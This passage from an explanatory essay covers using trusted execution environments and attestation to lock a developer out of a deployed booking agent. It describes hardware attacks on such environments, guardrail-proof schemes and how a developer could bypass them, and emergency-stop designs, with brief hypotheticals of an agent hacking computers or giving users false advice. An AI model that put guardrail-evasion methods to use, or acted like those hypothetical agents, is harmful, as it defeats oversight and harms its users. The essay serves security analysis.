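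The paper covers only running a finished model. It leaves out training, later adjusting a model with private data, and the connections between the many AI chips that a large model may need. It also leaves out copies of the weights kept elsewhere, though it warns that a badly protected backup could make the secrecy useless. So the agency couldn't use a sound proof about one cloud computer to learn what the developer does with the model anywhere else.

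The design mainly keeps data secret and code intact, and does much less to stop someone from switching the system off. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that cloud companies usually keep administrative controls for shutting down, copying or reconfiguring a service, even if their staff can't log in to it. They suggest restricting these controls as an additional safeguard.

A developer that runs the key server can still stop the model. If it refuses to release the key the next time the agency's computer restarts, the model won't load. For particularly risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key server offline until someone needs it. A developer could therefore prove that it can't read any bookings and still be able to shut down the agency's system. That may be the right arrangement for a model that can break into computers, but the developer should tell the agency about it instead of claiming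 to have no access.

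## What can such a proof not show?

Suppose a security firm checks the chip's signed statement for the travel agency and concludes that the developer has no login and can't secretly change the software. That conclusion holds only if the signature is genuine, and even a genuine signature covers only the software on one machine. The agency can't learn from the statement how the model will behave or whether the developer could regain access through another company.

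### Trusting whoever holds the machine

Attestation lets the agency stop relying on the developer's word, but it must then rely on the chip's manufacturer and on whoever physically holds the computer. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat trusted execution environments if the attacker has physical access. The first two worked only on computers with an older type of memory. A news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says that TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. According to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's protection for AI chips is affected because it relies on protected machines that use Intel's or AMD's technology.

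The equipment costs about $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses these chips. The post also says that the researchers forged an Intel statement with nonsensical fingerprints that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. A forged statement could lead the agency to send its hotel passwords to an ordinary computer whose operator can read everything. No one was known to have used TEE.fail in a real attack when the researchers announced it, according to The Hacker News (2025).

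Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps them "out of scope", and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Schneier on Security objects that these environments are supposed to guard against physical access. Both companies had stated the exclusion in their technical documents, but not every customer reads them. A RAND guide repeats one firm's claim that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access", which the 2025 attacks contradict.

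How much this matters to the agency depends on where the computer is. If the agency rents it from a large cloud company, the developer would have to get past the guards or find an accomplice inside. But if the developer hosts the model itself, as it did for the 40-room booking, the computer that the agency wants to lock the developer out of is already in the developer's building.

Guarding the hardware doesn't protect against every attack. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD's server chips that needs no physical access. It let a malicious cloud host read and alter the memory of protected machines and forge the statements that customers check.

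### Proving where a machine is

The processor's signed statement identifies the code but doesn't show which building the machine is in. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out that an operator could show customers a valid statement while running the system on a machine in its own back room. They propose combining the processor's statement with one from a separate security chip that the cloud company vouches for, and checking that both come from the same machine.

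Intel has proposed a simpler method, in which the machine's owner signs a certificate identifying the machine as theirs. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares the two methods. Intel's is easier to adopt, but the other can also check the host's own software, which an attacker might use to spy on a protected program.

Google now offers a check of its own for machines with Intel's technology. The customer takes an identifying number from the signed statement and looks it up in a public register. The register gives the machine's zone and the date when Google last issued its attestation certificates, according to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research company, has added the check to its software so that users can tell a Google data centre from "someone's basement". It would prefer Intel's certificates, because any hosting company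 could issue them.

Both Intel's proposal and the one by Rezabek and colleagues trust the cloud company's records and describe a single moment. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could remove an approved machine from the data centre, and the machine would keep passing the check, possibly for a long time, until its certificate expired or somebody updated the records. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from Intel, has no built-in way to cancel one machine's certificate early. The draft recommends short lifetimes, but Intel's own tool sets five years unless the issuer chooses otherwise.

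Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company won't tamper with its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This is convincing if all it could gain is a travel agency's bookings, but less so if the tampering is done by a single employee, who doesn't bear most of that damage, or under a government order that customers never hear about.

Instead of relying on one cloud company, the agency could run the same system with three and compare the results. If at least one host was honest, the comparison would reveal that another had altered the model, although the agency would have to allow for normal variation in the model's answers. But each host would also hold the customers' data. If each independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would rise to about 6%.

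### The right model can still behave badly

A fingerprint of the weights can prove that the agency is running version 8 of the booking model, but it doesn't reveal that version's one-in-fifty ordering fault. Tests can find a fault that common, but they cannot currently rule out behaviour deliberately hidden in a model.

A developer could instead prove that a safety check separate from the model ran on every answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents running on OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. A guardrail here is a program that screens what an agent receives, does or writes. The developer puts a published guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, then loads its own private agent, which must work through the guardrail. For each answer, the environment can produce a signed statement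 containing one fingerprint of the guardrail program and another of the request and answer together.

A user can check this statement without seeing how the developer built the agent. The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the check detected every change.

The protected system was 34% slower on average, with individual steps taking 25% to 38% longer. Creating the signed statement took another tenth of a second. The researchers consider these delays acceptable for a chatbot, and they would hardly matter for hotel bookings. The computer also cost 18.5 times as much to rent, but that is about $140 a month instead of $8.

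Jin and colleagues nevertheless insist that their method is not a proof of safety. One reason is that guardrails make mistakes. The content filter they used caught 54% of the unsafe material in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. A malicious developer can also study the published guardrail and try different ways to bypass it until one works. The paper's example is a financial news agent that gives users false advice and still presents a valid proof.

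The fingerprint also doesn't cover the private agent. If the program around the agent has a flaw, the agent might run commands that bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest letting developers load only written instructions, which can't run as code. Their agents also used models on other companies' computers, so users have to decide whether to trust those companies, as they did in the Nous Research experiment.

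The method seems most useful against a developer that advertises a safety filter and then leaves it off to save money. It would do much less to stop a developer that is actively trying to deceive its users.

### Ways back in from outside the machine

An AI agent's accounts are usually on other companies' computers. If the developer used its own name to open the agency's account with a hotel chain, the developer could call the chain's help desk, prove its identity and get a new password. Nothing on the protected computer would change, so the fingerprint would still match. Twitter could presumably have reset the password of the Nous Research agent's account in the same way. The agency can reduce this risk by opening every account itself and removing the developer's contact details, but the hotel chain will still be able to give someone else access.

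A developer that is locked out can't hand over a customer's data, but a court or government may order it to write an update that lets it back in. The developer can't comply alone if the computer accepts only updates that the agency has signed. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in.

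The government could go to the cloud company instead. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns about national security letters, which are US demands for records that can bar the recipient from telling the customer. The US issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The post speculates that a letter could also force a chipmaker to reveal its secret keys. That seems doubtful, because these letters cover only limited kinds of customer records, but a government might have other, broader powers. An agency with reason to fear such orders should ask which countries' laws apply to its cloud company and chipmaker as well as to its developer.

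The agency may eventually have to give the developer access again, because software needs security fixes. Chips need them too, and customers can't write those themselves. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different flaw, which AMD chose to address even though exploiting it requires physical access. Somebody also has to examine the code of each update to the protected program. A developer that wanted to regain access could wait until an urgent fix was needed, when the agency would be least inclined to spend a week checking it.

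### Lockout or repair?

The more the agency restricts the developer's access, the less the developer can do when something goes wrong. A developer with no access can't repair version 8 or halt an AI agent that has started breaking into hotels' computers.

There are three main ways to handle this conflict.

| Arrangement | Can the developer repair a fault? | Can it stop a dangerous system? | What the arrangement gives up |
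|---|---|---|---|
| Full lockout | No | No, only the agency or the host can | Repairs, and a stop that works if the agency and host do nothing |
| Access with the customer's consent | Yes, once the agency agrees | Yes, once the agency agrees | Speed, and protection for outsiders if the agency refuses |
| Emergency access with a public record | Yes, if the emergency power covers changes | Yes, at once | The assurance that nothing happens without the agency's consent |

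Under a full lockout, the agency can still ask the host to switch the computer off and then set up a new system with a corrected model. But it could lose any accounts whose passwords are stored only in the old program, so it should arrange beforehand to recover them, as the team behind the Nous Research experiment did.

Requiring the agency's consent avoids much of this trouble. The developer prepares a repair, and the computer installs it only after the agency has signed it. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in which the Pentagon tests each new model and can turn it down. Phala, which sells protected computing, describes a stricter version in which anyone who changes a program must register its new fingerprint on a public ledger before the program can obtain its keys.

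The weakness of requiring the agency's consent is that getting it can take time. Suppose the developer discovers the 40-room fault at 6 p.m. on a Friday, when the agency's office is closed until Monday. The AI agent will take about 200 bookings over the weekend. At one error in fifty, about 4 will be wrong, and each will cost $10,800 too much, for a total of $43,200. If the developer could stop the model at once, the agency would instead lose the weekend's other bookings, worth about $8,000 at a profit of $40 each.

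The agency would therefore benefit that weekend if the developer could stop the model in an emergency. But if the model made only one error in 500 bookings, the expected loss from leaving it running would be $4,320, and stopping it would cost the agency more than the fault. The developer might stop it anyway to protect its own reputation, or use the power to pressure the agency in a dispute over fees.

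A public record makes that kind of abuse easier to prove. The protected program could refuse an emergency instruction unless it already appeared on a public list with the time and the developer's signature. The developer then couldn't deny having used the power. It would also struggle to obey a secret government order, so a government might oppose the design. But the record doesn't prevent misuse, and a thief with the developer's key could stop the model before anyone read the entry. An entry that describes a fault in detail could also help attackers exploit it elsewhere, so the developer may need to announce the stop first and publish the details later.

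The program also needs a rule for what to do if it can't reach the public list. If it shuts down, anyone who can cut its internet connection can stop the agency's business. If it keeps running, a host that wants to keep a dangerous system going can block the stop instruction by blocking the list. It seems reasonable for a booking agent to keep running for a few hours, making only refundable bookings. A model that can break into computers should probably shut down within minutes.

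These powers can be granted separately. The agency could let the developer stop the model in an emergency but not read its bookings or install anything new, and repairs could require the agency's signature. That would have limited the weekend's losses without exposing any customer's name. But if the system could seriously harm outsiders, the agency shouldn't be able to refuse an emergency stop, whoever has the power to order one.

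A full lockout makes the most sense for a short, simple job where people fear interference more than faults. Suppose several hotels submit secret bids to host a conference, and a protected program opens them all at noon and announces the lowest. The developer has no good reason to change the program that morning, and if it crashes, the hotels can bid again.
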